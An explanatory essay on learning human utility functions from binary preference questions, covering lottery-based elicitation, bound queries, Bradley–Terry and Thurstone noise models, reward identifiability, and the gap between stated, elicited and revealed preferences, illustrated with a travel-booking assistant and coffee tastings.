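# Learning human values from binary preference questions, and the gap between stated and elicited utilities

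## What is a binary preference query, and why use it to learn values?

A binary preference query is a question about which of two options a person prefers. An analyst or a computer program can use a series of answers to calculate how much the person values different outcomes. Experimenters began measuring the value of money this way in the 1940s, and decision analysts later brought the method to hospitals and companies. AI developers now use it to give systems a model of what people want.

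Suppose a travel assistant program is booking a traveller's journey to an event, and only two tickets are left. The first is for a train that is certain to arrive two hours late. The second involves a tight connection, with a 0.70 probability that the traveller arrives on time and a 0.30 probability that they miss the event altogether. The right ticket depends on how bad lateness is for this traveller, which the timetable doesn't show. Arriving two hours late is almost as bad as staying at home for a guest at a short wedding ceremony, but only an annoyance for someone going to a two-day conference. The assistant lacks this information about the traveller, but it can prompt them to choose between the two tickets.

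### Outcomes, prospects and utilities

The example contains three outcomes (on time, two hours late, event missed) and two prospects. A prospect is an option whose result is either certain or determined by chance, with known probabilities. *Utility Assessment Methods* (Farquhar, 1982), a survey of the techniques then available to decision analysts, calls every prospect a gamble, and calls a gamble with only one possible result, such as the late train, "degenerate".

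A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that options with higher expected numbers are the preferred ones. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, and prospects p and q give that outcome the probabilities p(x) and q(x), then the person prefers p to q exactly when

Σ p(x)u(x) > Σ q(x)u(x).

We can set the utility of arriving on time at 1 and of missing the event at 0. The only unknown is then L, the utility of arriving two hours late. The train is worth L and the connection is worth 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70, so the assistant should book the train if L is above 0.70 and the connection if L is below it. A conference-goer with L = 0.8 should get the train, and a wedding guest with L = 0.2 should get the connection.

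Both of these people rank the three outcomes in the same order. The assistant can't choose a ticket from this ordinal information, because the same ranking is consistent with either one. It needs cardinal information, which also includes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. The conference-goer's numbers are 1, 0.8 and 0. Squaring them gives 1, 0.64 and 0, which preserves the ranking, but the train's 0.64 is now below the connection's 0.70, so the assistant books the wrong ticket. Stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the choice. If on time counts as 100 and missing the event as −100, lateness comes out at 60 and the connection at 40, so the train is still better. Farquhar states the general rule that if u is a utility function for someone's preferences, so is a + bu, for any constant a and any positive b. The zero point and the unit are conventions, as they are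 for temperature.

All this holds only for a person whose preferences obey certain axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Moscati explains in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, a history of the first attempts to measure utility, that the person must have a definite preference, or definite indifference, between any two gambles. She must also understand the odds without distorting them, and get no utility from the act of gambling itself. A traveller who hates running through stations with a suitcase breaks the last condition. She may turn down the connection for reasons unrelated to L, and an assistant that treats her answer as evidence about lateness will then misinterpret it.

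Unlike a utility function, which describes a person's preferences, a reward function is the numerical score that developers train an AI system to maximize. Developers can fit a function to people's answers and then use it as the reward. The travel assistant doesn't need a reward function, because it can compute the expected utility of each ticket and book the one with the higher value.

### Why the system has to ask

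Value learning is the idea that a system should infer what people want, because its designers cannot write it down in full. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) illustrates the difficulty with advice about prenatal tests, some of which raise the risk of miscarriage. Each outcome combines five attributes: the type of test, the condition of the fetus, a possible loss of the pregnancy, what the parents know and whether a later pregnancy succeeds. After impossible and very unlikely combinations were removed, more than 70 outcomes remained, and each needed a numerical utility.

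Utilities also differ from patient to patient. Chajewska, Koller and Parr found that the best course of action depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, so a single rule rarely suits everyone. Clinicians had often used one "universal" utility function for all patients, which led them to recommend that all women over 35 be tested. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, makes the same point about software that makes decisions for its users, whose utilities can vary widely even when the facts of the situation are the same.

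An assistant can to some extent guess a person's values, which reduces the number of questions it needs to ask but doesn't replace them. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) had a large language model estimate a person's trade-offs before that person had made any choices, for instance how many Swiss francs a given traveller would pay to save an hour. They used the estimate as the starting point for a statistical model, which then updates as choices come in. Across seven collections of choice data, five of them about cars, beer or credit cards rather than journeys, this raised the accuracy of the first predictions by 5 to 40 percentage points compared with starting from no information. But on most of the collections, an estimate made from a description of the task alone helped almost as much as one that also used the person's profile, so the gain apparently comes mostly from information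 about people in general rather than about the individual.

The questioning can still be short, because a decision seldom depends on the whole utility function. Boutilier observes that some outcomes cannot occur in a given case, and that others barely affect which option is best. The travel assistant doesn't need the exact value of L, because it would choose the same ticket whether L is 0.8 or 0.95. In one set-up from *Value of Information* (2026), an assistant sees which flights a user preferred in earlier rounds, and may then ask only one multiple-choice question, about a single aspect of the user's preferences, before it picks among three new flights.

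The query could instead ask the person to fill in a blank, as many methods in Farquhar's catalogue do. The assistant could ask, "How likely would the connection have to be to work before you found the two tickets equally good?" An answer of 0.8 would give L directly. The binary form fixes the probability at 0.70 and asks only which ticket the traveller wants. (Decision analysts call this kind of comparison, between a sure outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes, a standard gamble.) *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013), a 1998 paper that went online later, justifies the binary form on the grounds that answering yes or no is easier for the user than naming a number. That is plausible, but it is a claim about human psychology and needs its own evidence. The drawback is that a binary answer gives less information, since "the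 train" shows only that L is above 0.70.

Binary queries need not involve chance. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues mixed lottery questions with plain ones, which ask whether one outcome is better than another. Taken at face value, a plain answer is ordinal, meaning that it ranks the outcomes without measuring how much better one is. "Would you rather be two hours late or miss the event?" is easy to answer, but the answer doesn't help the travel assistant.

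### Stated, elicited and revealed values

The assistant has three kinds of evidence about the traveller, and they can disagree.

She may describe her values directly, for example by rating the importance of punctuality nine out of ten. The weights, ratings, rankings and rules she gives make up her stated utility. She may also answer a series of binary queries, from which the assistant infers that L lies above 0.70. The utility function inferred from her answers is her elicited utility, though she never said the number and might not recognise it. A preference inferred from her actual behaviour, such as her past bookings, is a revealed preference.

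Economists have long disagreed about whether to trust answers to hypothetical questions. In 1931 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published an experiment on preferences in which one person chose between fictional commodities. Moscati recounts how Milton Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis objected in 1942 that a satisfactory experiment needs "actual reactions to actual stimuli". People who risk nothing by answering may answer carelessly or be wrong about what they would do. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, takes nearly the opposite view. He expects little progress in learning what people want from public policy by observing their actual behavior. He is more hopeful about surveys that pose hypothetical choices, because researchers can ask about situations that "nature" has never offered.

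Manski's argument has some force for the travel assistant. The traveller may never have faced a connection with a 0.70 chance of success, and if her employer paid for the earlier tickets, her bookings are poor evidence of what she wanted. But Friedman and Wallis's worry is still a reason to check elicited utilities against behaviour where it can be observed.

Writers use the three words differently, and they disagree about which one describes the answers to binary queries. Manski uses "stated-choice" analysis to mean the analysis of answers to hypothetical choices, which he contrasts with revealed preference. Arcanjo and colleagues likewise describe six of their seven collections as stated-choice experiments and only the seventh, travel diaries of real trips in London, as revealed.

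Several papers on AI do the reverse. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Some participants also scored and ranked the features that had influenced them. The paper calls these reports "self-reported preferences" and the weights that the researchers inferred from the choices "revealed preferences". In the terms above, the self-reports are stated and the inferred weights are elicited. An economist of Manski's school would call the choices "stated" too, because no real kidney depended on any answer.

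Studies that question language models instead of people have spread the second usage further. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) treats the principles a model gives in reply to general prompts as its stated preferences, and its decisions in described scenarios as revealed ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also applies "revealed" to choices in written moral dilemmas. (One version of its test lets the model reply "equal" or "depends"; a query without such replies is a forced choice.) *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a choice between two tasks as revealed only because the model must then carry out the task it picked. A reported gap between "stated" and "revealed" values may therefore be between what subjects said and what they did, or only between two kinds of answers, so readers should first check what the subjects did.

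### From interviews to training data

Friedman and Wallis's complaint shaped the first well-known experiment of this kind. In 1949 Frederick Mosteller, a statistician at Harvard, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, gave ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen a dollar each per session and offered them gambles on poker dice. Players won between 2.5 cents and $5.07 if they beat the displayed hand and lost 5 cents if they didn't. Each offer was a binary query, to play or pass, with real money at stake. Mosteller and Nogee varied the sums and the odds to look for gambles at which a player was indifferent, and from these they calculated what various amounts of money were worth to that player. Moscati reports that they concluded utility could be measured.

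People who did this professionally called it decision analysis, a term that became popular in the 1960s according to *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis* (2020). Keeney's 1975 survey, *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, lists applications to the siting of airports and power plants, corporate objectives, medical treatment and personal investment. Analysts learned their clients' preferences by interviewing them. Farquhar describes five steps: prepare the person, establish the general shape of their preferences (whether more is always better, for instance), have them compare gambles, fit a utility function and check it for consistency. Analysts expected inconsistent answers and let people change their minds, so the interview was partly a way for clients to work out what they thought.

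Interviews with patients could be gruelling. Chajewska, Koller and Parr quote a typical question, in which the patient imagines living with a certain condition and must say whether she would take a pill that will either cure it or kill her painlessly. The interviewer repeats the question with different cure rates until her answer changes, then moves on to the next outcome. People found the questions hard, needed training, and often still contradicted themselves. The interviews took several hours per patient, so they were unlikely to be widely used.

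In the late 1990s computer scientists began to automate the process and, above all, shorten it. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues started from a database of complete utility functions and sorted them into clusters, so that one course of action was close to the best for everyone in a cluster. A tree of yes-or-no questions then assigned each new patient to a cluster. The 2000 paper replaced the clusters with a probability distribution over the patient's possible utilities, and chose each question for its expected effect on the decision. The interviewers had tried to describe a person's preferences in full, but *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes the aim as learning enough about a user's preferences to make a good or optimal decision.

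People worried about very powerful AI wanted to recover a person's full set of preferences. An undated entry on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to rationality and the risks of AI, uses the term "utility extraction" for acquiring a person's preferences semi-automatically. It proposes building the result into a "Friendly AI", so that the system's goals would not differ from ours if its abilities grew very suddenly. According to the entry, a serious obstacle is that real people behave inconsistently, so methods that assume consistency can recover only trivial utility functions. It mentions two ways around this, both of which assume that people have a true utility function. One treats inconsistent choices as random departures from that function, and the other attributes them to habits that sometimes overrule deliberate choice.

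Machine learning has since adopted the binary query on a much larger scale. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025), a textbook, presents learning from comparisons as an alternative to defining a system's goal by hand, with applications from robot movement to language models. Decision analysts asked one patient about one decision, and she could object to the recommendation, whereas a trained system applies what it has inferred from many people's answers to situations that none of them had in mind when they answered.

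## How much can yes-or-no answers reveal about a utility function?

Even if a traveller answers every question honestly and without mistakes, her answers can leave most of her utility function undetermined. How much they determine depends on which options the assistant offers her and on what it can safely assume about how her answers depend on her values.

### Choices between certain outcomes

Suppose first that no question involves chance. The traveller compares every pair of outcomes, such as arriving on time with arriving two hours late, or arriving late with missing the event. If she can always answer (completeness) and her answers never form a cycle (transitivity), the assistant can rank the outcomes from worst to best and give better outcomes higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states this as a theorem for any finite set of options.

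Asking a traveller which of two outcomes she prefers reveals only the order of her utilities. If a utility function u fits her answers, so does f(u) for any increasing function f. A traveller whose utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0.62 and 0 gives the same answers as one whose utilities are 1, 0.01 and 0. Once the assistant has the full ranking, more questions of this kind don't help, because it can already predict the answers.

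Yes-or-no answers don't show how much better one option is than another, which can lead to the wrong choice even when the options involve no gambles. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two language models' replies to three prompts. Model B gives the better reply twice because its spelling and style are tidier. Model A gives the better reply once, by avoiding a dangerous medical error. B wins more often, but if each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2 and the medical correction is worth 100, A is much better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only which reply won can find the best model for every possible set of preferences. This is a worst-case result, so counting wins may still work where all the improvements matter about equally.

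### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Lotteries supply the missing scale. Besides completeness and transitivity, von Neumann and Morgenstern imposed two conditions on a person's preferences between them.

Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, she finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. For the traveller, some chance of making the connection must make the two tickets equally attractive. One objection is that no risk of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who say this would presumably accept the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

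Independence requires that a preference survive when the same extra possibility is mixed into both options. If the traveller prefers the train to the connection, she must still prefer it when there is a 10% chance that a strike will cancel both. (People break this condition in well-known ways, sometimes on purpose.)

The theorem states that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. This function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so only its zero point and unit can be chosen freely.

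We can give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, each outcome x between them has a probability p at which she is indifferent between x for sure and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and chance 1 − p of the worst. The two must have equal expected utility, so u(x) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The utilities of the best and worst outcomes therefore determine all the others. If we instead gave the worst outcome utility a and the best a + b, x would get p(a + b) + (1 − p)a = a + bp, which is the same function on another scale. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. This reduces every lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome, and she prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance.

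A single lottery question about a connection with a 0.30 chance of success can therefore distinguish the traveller who values lateness at 0.62 from the one who values it at 0.01. But even a full set of answers can't show how much is at stake for a person overall. Two travellers might give the same answer to every lottery question even if missing the event would devastate one and mildly disappoint the other.

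### Bound queries step by step

The theorem guarantees that an indifference probability exists, but the assistant still has to find it. In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier (2012) consider it practically impossible for people to name this probability with confidence. A yes-or-no question, which they call a bound query, instead gives an upper or lower bound on the utility of the sure outcome. That utility is below p if the user prefers the gamble at probability p, and above p if she prefers the sure outcome.

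Suppose two hours' lateness is worth 0.62 to the traveller. The assistant doesn't know this, so it starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly asks about the midpoint of the interval that is left.

| Chance that the connection works | Her choice | Range left for the utility of lateness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | train | 0.50 to 1 |
| 0.75 | connection | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | connection | 0.50 to 0.625 |
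| 0.5625 | train | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

Each answer halves the interval, so n answers reduce its width to 1/2ⁿ. Four answers leave a sixteenth of the scale, and seven leave less than a hundredth. No other scheme of yes-or-no questions can guarantee a narrower interval, because n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases. If the real connection has a 0.70 chance of working, the assistant could have booked it after the third answer, which showed that lateness was worth less than 0.625.

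This takes many questions when there are many outcomes. A problem with 70 outcomes, roughly as many as in the prenatal testing problem, has 68 unknown utilities, so asking four questions about each would take 272 questions.

The questions also get harder as the interval shrinks. In the third, the traveller had to compare an outcome worth 0.62 with a gamble worth 0.625. Hui and Boutilier note this difficulty, and in their study of software toolbars they used only probabilities in steps of 0.1. The search also can't recover from a wrong answer. If the traveller had chosen the train by mistake at 0.75, the assistant would have searched only between 0.75 and 1 from then on.

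Singpurwalla (2009), in *The Utility of Reliability and Survival*, estimates each utility from many answers. The person chooses between the same sure outcome and gambles at many different probabilities. The analyst fits a curve for how likely she is to choose the gamble at each probability, and takes the probability where the curve crosses 50% as the utility of the sure outcome. The rest of the curve measures how inconsistent her choices are.

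### When noise helps

People choose less consistently between options that are close in value. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that Mosteller and Nogee's poker-dice experiment already showed this. The players didn't always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but they chose it more often the greater its advantage. If an analyst knows exactly how the frequency of each choice depends on the difference in utility, they can infer the size of that difference from the frequencies.

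Suppose our traveller often visits the same city. When only hotels A and B have rooms, the traveller books A 73% of the time, and when only B and C have rooms, the traveller books B 88% of the time. Suppose also that the log-odds of choosing one hotel over another equal the difference between their scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 for A over B and ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 for B over C, so the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, B is worth about 0.67, and the assistant can work this out without asking about lotteries. A perfectly consistent traveller would have booked A over B and B over C every time, and the assistant would have learned only the ranking.

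These inferences depend on knowing the form of the noise. If it follows a Cauchy distribution, in which large lapses are more common than the logistic formula implies, the same two percentages give B a utility of 0.74. The assistant could test this by seeing how often she books A over C, which should be about 95% of the time with logistic noise and 91% with Cauchy noise. But the test works only if the same kind of noise affects every pair.

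Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain that choices reveal nothing about preferences without some assumption about the noise. Even if a person chooses one option most of the time, she may prefer the other on average. Suppose the first option seems better to her by 1 unit on 80% of days and worse by 9 units on the other 20%. She chooses it 80% of the time, yet on average it is worse by 1 unit (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). The analyst sees only her choices, so can't check for this directly.

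Response times can help show which option is preferred. People generally decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. In the example, the rare choices of the second option would be quick, because on those days it seems far better. If those choices are slow, the hidden advantage cannot be that large. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that when one option wins most of the time, and the choices of the other are not too fast by comparison, the majority choice is the preferred one, whatever the shape of the noise. They assume that a larger difference always produces a faster decision.

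Noise can also vary between pairs for reasons unrelated to value. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected reply in both cases, so the logistic formula treats the corrections as equally important. They add that a typical training set contains only one comparison for each pair of replies, which isn't enough to estimate how often people would choose one over the other.

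Raters then stated how much they would pay for the better of two replies, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary choices. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same quantity it had to predict. Still, the difference should have been small if the binary model had already captured strength of preference.

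Xing (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, in which an important difference looks small, in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. A comparison may be "hard because close", when two replies are about equally good, or "hard because hidden", when one contains a serious flaw that raters rarely notice. Both produce votes near 50–50. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where Δ is the true difference in value, β measures how much attention the rater gives that pair, and η is a default tendency, such as favoring confident prose.

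If defaults are free to vary, votes can't identify the values. Any values, with any levels of attention, fit the data perfectly when each pair's default is set to the observed log-odds minus βΔ, and collecting more votes doesn't rule them out. If defaults are zero, the majorities reveal the correct order within each pair, but gaps of any size will fit as long as attention is free to vary.

Assuming equal attention when attention is unequal can even reverse the order. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C. Raters compare each pair equally often and choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank B above A because B's easily noticed advantage over C raises its score so much.

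Another assumption, about the size of the noise, fixes the unit of measurement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, with Gaussian noise of unknown size, multiplying all the rewards and the noise by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model removes this ambiguity by fixing the size of the noise, which leaves only the zero point free. The unit then depends on how consistently someone answers. If a person becomes half as noisy, all the gaps between her scores double, although she values everything as before.

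Finally, the comparisons have to link all the options, either directly or through other options. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of raters who compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. A model fitted to their answers will still score everything, but the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a score for code.

### Which reward functions fit the same answers

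There is a further ambiguity when a system acts over many steps, because a person judges a whole course of events while a reward function scores each step. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the size of this ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In their model, a trajectory is a sequence of steps, each leading from one state to another. The person judges a trajectory by its total reward, with each step weighted γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they would produce the same answer to every possible question.

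Suppose people compare whole trajectories, with logistic noise in their answers. The answers don't reveal the rewards for steps that no trajectory can reach, and they don't fully determine when the reward arrives. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. A state's number counts positively on arrival and negatively on departure, so over an endless trajectory everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state. If all starting states have the same number, every total shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes. This adjustment, called potential shaping, is harmless because it never changes which behaviour is best. If people can also compare fragments, including a single step against no step, their answers rule out potential shaping, and only the rewards for impossible steps remain undetermined.

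Error-free choices between lotteries over trajectories reveal almost as much, but they also leave the scale of the reward open, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem suggests. Error-free comparisons of the trajectories themselves reveal only their order, so they are less informative than noisy ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that this surprising advantage of noise depends on its exact logistic form and on unlimited data. They also doubt that real people fit the assumed model perfectly.

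Ambiguity matters only if the remaining candidate utility functions would lead the system to act differently. If the system stays in the environment where it learned and only needs to find the best behaviour there, most kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues studied are sufficient. The exception is error-free rankings, which are not enough when actions have uncertain results, as the example of the traveller's two tickets showed.

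A new environment is more dangerous because steps that were unreachable before may become possible, and their learned rewards will depend on how the algorithm happened to fill in values that the data left open. A subtler problem arises when the data show only the average reward of an action. Suppose an assistant has worked out, from watching the traveller, that a connection with a 0.70 chance of success is worth 0.70 to her. Her utilities could be 1 for arriving on time and 0 for missing the event, but they could also be 0.4 for arriving on time and 1.4 for missing it, since 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 1.4 = 0.70. As long as the timetable stays the same, both functions lead to the same ticket. If the chance of success rises to 0.90, the connection is worth 0.90 under the first function and 0.50 under the second. If arriving late is worth 0.62, an assistant that learned the second function would then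 switch to the train, even though the connection had become more reliable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, with data of this kind, the learned average reward of an action could take any value wherever the probabilities of its results have changed. The theorem applies to much of what a system can learn by watching someone act, but not to comparisons of trajectories, because there the person sees what happened and judges each result separately. This favors asking about outcomes directly, as bound queries do. An assistant that has learned the utility of each outcome can recalculate an action's average utility when the timetable changes.

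### Recovering weights from given or chosen questions

When there are too many outcomes to ask about one by one, designers often assume that utility is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features such as a ticket's punctuality and cheapness. This assumption can provide a scale without lotteries or noise. Suppose punctuality has weight w and cheapness has weight 1 − w, with both features measured on known scales. If one ticket is better than another by a on punctuality and worse by b on cheapness, the traveller prefers it exactly when wa > (1 − w)b, which means w > b/(a + b). Her choice between two certain tickets therefore puts a bound on w.

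*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) asks how many such answers a system needs. It considers two goals, predicting a person's answers to new questions and recovering the weights in their utility function. It also distinguishes passive learning, where the system doesn't control the questions, from active learning, where it composes them.

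Even a passive learner can easily predict error-free answers. The number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and about doubles when the tolerated error rate is halved. With noisy answers, the number can grow exponentially in the worst case as the tolerated error shrinks. This happens when every question compares two nearly identical tickets, so the answers are almost coin flips. Ge and colleagues show that prediction becomes manageable again under the standard noise models when the pairs are reasonably spread out.

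A passive learner can predict answers without recovering the weights, even when the answers contain no noise. Suppose one ticket in every pair is both cheaper and more punctual. Everyone chooses that ticket, whatever their weights, so the assistant can predict every answer and still learn nothing about how the traveller would trade money against time. Its accuracy on these questions is therefore no evidence that it will choose well between a cheaper ticket and a more punctual one.

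Noise can help a passive learner estimate the weights if its form is known. The rate at which the traveller mistakenly passes over the better ticket indicates how much better it is for her, which reveals something about her weights. Ge and colleagues extend an earlier result for the Bradley–Terry model to a wider class of noise. In all these cases, the error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, provided the pairs vary enough across all the features. This again depends on having the right model of the noise.

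An active learner doesn't need that help because it can compose pairs that force a trade-off. It can then halve the range of each weight in turn, as the bound queries did for lateness. Without noise, ten times more precision takes only three or four extra questions per weight. To handle noise, Ge and colleagues' method repeats each question and takes the majority answer. The last questions compare the most closely matched options, so ten times more precision then requires about a hundred times as many repetitions.

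Their method also assumes that the system can produce a pair of options with exactly the differences it wants. There may be no real train tickets like that, and invented options can be hard to understand. Training data for language models only partly resemble the active case. Ge and colleagues argue for the resemblance on the grounds that developers select the pairs before anyone judges them, which can keep out useless pairs. But their algorithm is fast because it chooses each question based on the answers so far.

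## How is a utility function fitted to noisy or contradictory answers?

A traveller who answers enough questions will eventually contradict herself, and then no utility function agrees with all her answers. Analysts therefore assume a model of how probable each answer is, given her utilities, and look for the utilities that make her actual answers most probable.

### Two models of noisy choice

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the fact that people who compare the same two handwriting specimens twice don't always prefer the same one. He proposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time. Impressions of specimen 1 scatter around an average S₁ in a bell curve with standard deviation σ₁, and impressions of specimen 2 scatter around S₂ with standard deviation σ₂. The judge picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the two impressions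 vary independently,

P(1 chosen over 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The full version also allows the two impressions to be correlated, because a judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens. But a separate correlation for every pair would always leave more unknowns than observed proportions, so Thurstone described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Case V, the simplest, gives every specimen the same standard deviation and uses it as the unit of the scale.

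Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains, his interest came from taste tests, where people judge more easily if they try only a few samples at a time. Each option i has a positive "worth" πᵢ, and

P(i chosen over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

If an option's score is the logarithm of its worth, the log-odds of choosing i over j equal the score of i minus the score of j. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace this model, which is older than its name, to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on chess, and collect more than twenty ways to derive it. One derivation assumes that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Daniel McFadden's logit model in economics is closely related, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces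 the development from that model to current methods for training language models.

### A worked example

Suppose someone tastes coffees blind, two at a time. She chooses A over B in 8 of 10 trials, and B over C in 7 of 10. The odds are 8/2 = 4 and 7/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over C should be 4 × 7/3 ≈ 9.3, or a probability of about 90%. If C has a score of 0, then B has ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 and A has 0.85 + ln 4 ≈ 2.23. Rescaled so that A is 1 and C is 0, B is 0.38.

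Thurstone's Case V predicts 91% from the same answers and also puts B at 0.38. The two models usually agree this closely, so the choice between them seldom matters. The small number of tastings creates much more uncertainty, since a 95% confidence interval for the 90% prediction runs from about 54% to 99%.

Now suppose she also compares A with C. There are then three proportions to explain but only two gaps between scores to adjust, so an exact fit is unlikely. The analyst instead maximizes the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to all the answers together:

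L = ∏ [πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]^aᵢⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is the number of times she chose i over j, and the product covers every ordered pair. A computer starts with equal worths and adjusts them until L stops rising. At that point each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The fit therefore depends only on how often each pair came up and how many times each option won in total. It makes no difference which opponents an option beat.

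Suppose that in 100 tastings of each pair, A beats B 80 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C only 60 times. The best-fitting scores predict 67%, 57% and 73%. Each prediction is off by 13 percentage points because the fit spreads the conflict evenly over the three pairs. Bradley describes a test that compares the likelihood of this fit with that of a model that gives every pair its own probability. If the scoring model were right, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Here it is 23.3, which shows that the model is wrong. With the same percentages but only 10 tastings of each pair, it would be 2.3, which is too low to reject the model.

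Changing the shape of the noise wouldn't help. If B is better than C, the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B. She should then choose A over C at least 80% of the time under any model in which a larger gap on a single scale always makes the choice more reliable. If the true rate is 60%, something besides the three scores affects her choices. Bradley found the model usually fitted data from food and consumer tests. Where it failed, one or more of the products often had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have influenced comparisons involving those products.

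When the model fits, it can predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. Bradley analyses 372 judgments of four versions of a product, in which no taster compared the third version with the fourth. The fitted worths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that tasters would choose the third about 62% of the time. The test gave no reason to doubt the model. If people answer as the model assumes, the fitted scores approach the true ones as answers accumulate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many proofs of this result.

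Unanimous answers cause a different problem. If the taster had chosen A over B all 10 times, a larger gap would always make her answers more probable, so the best-fitting gap would be infinite. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite scores: however we split the options into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Analysts can avoid the problem by adding imaginary answers, but the size of the gap then depends on how many they add. Half a win for each coffee gives a gap of ln(10.5/0.5) ≈ 3.0, and a whole win for each gives ln(11/1) ≈ 2.4. *ResponseRank* notes the same problem in language-model training, where raters usually see each pair only once. Neural networks tend to give similar options similar scores, which keeps the gaps finite in practice, but these gaps can be a weak and unreliable measure of preference strength.

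### Strong preferences or careful answers?

The fitted utility gap between two options depends on how consistently a person answers as well as on how much they care. Let the log-odds of choosing A over B be (u(A) − u(B))/s, where s is the noise in the answers. Anna mildly prefers A (a gap of 1) but answers carefully (s = 0.5). Ben strongly prefers A (a gap of 4) but answers carelessly (s = 2). Both have log-odds of 2 and choose A 88% of the time, so an analyst can't tell them apart from these choices.

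Experiments in which the right answer is known show how much carefulness, or skill, can vary. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people, who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so everyone faced the same true differences. Yet the fitted effect of one step of difference ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 log-odds. That corresponds to choosing the closer bar about 61% of the time for one participant and 94% for another. If these had been choices between flights, an analyst might have concluded that the second person cared six times as much. (This matters especially when a system adds up the scores of many people.)

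For one person's decisions, the mixture is often harmless. If s is the same for every question, it stretches the whole scale equally, and coffee B stays at 0.38. But noise can also differ between options. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) gives an example in which judges prefer specimen B to A, and C to B, 71% of the time each. Impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. The true distance from B to C is therefore 1.5 times the distance from A to B, whereas Case V would make the two distances equal.

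Assumptions about noise can change what a study concludes about rationality. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2000 analysis by Buschena and Zilberman of choices between gambles. The choices seemed to contradict expected utility theory when Buschena and Zilberman assumed equal noise throughout, but no rival theory did better once they let the noise vary.

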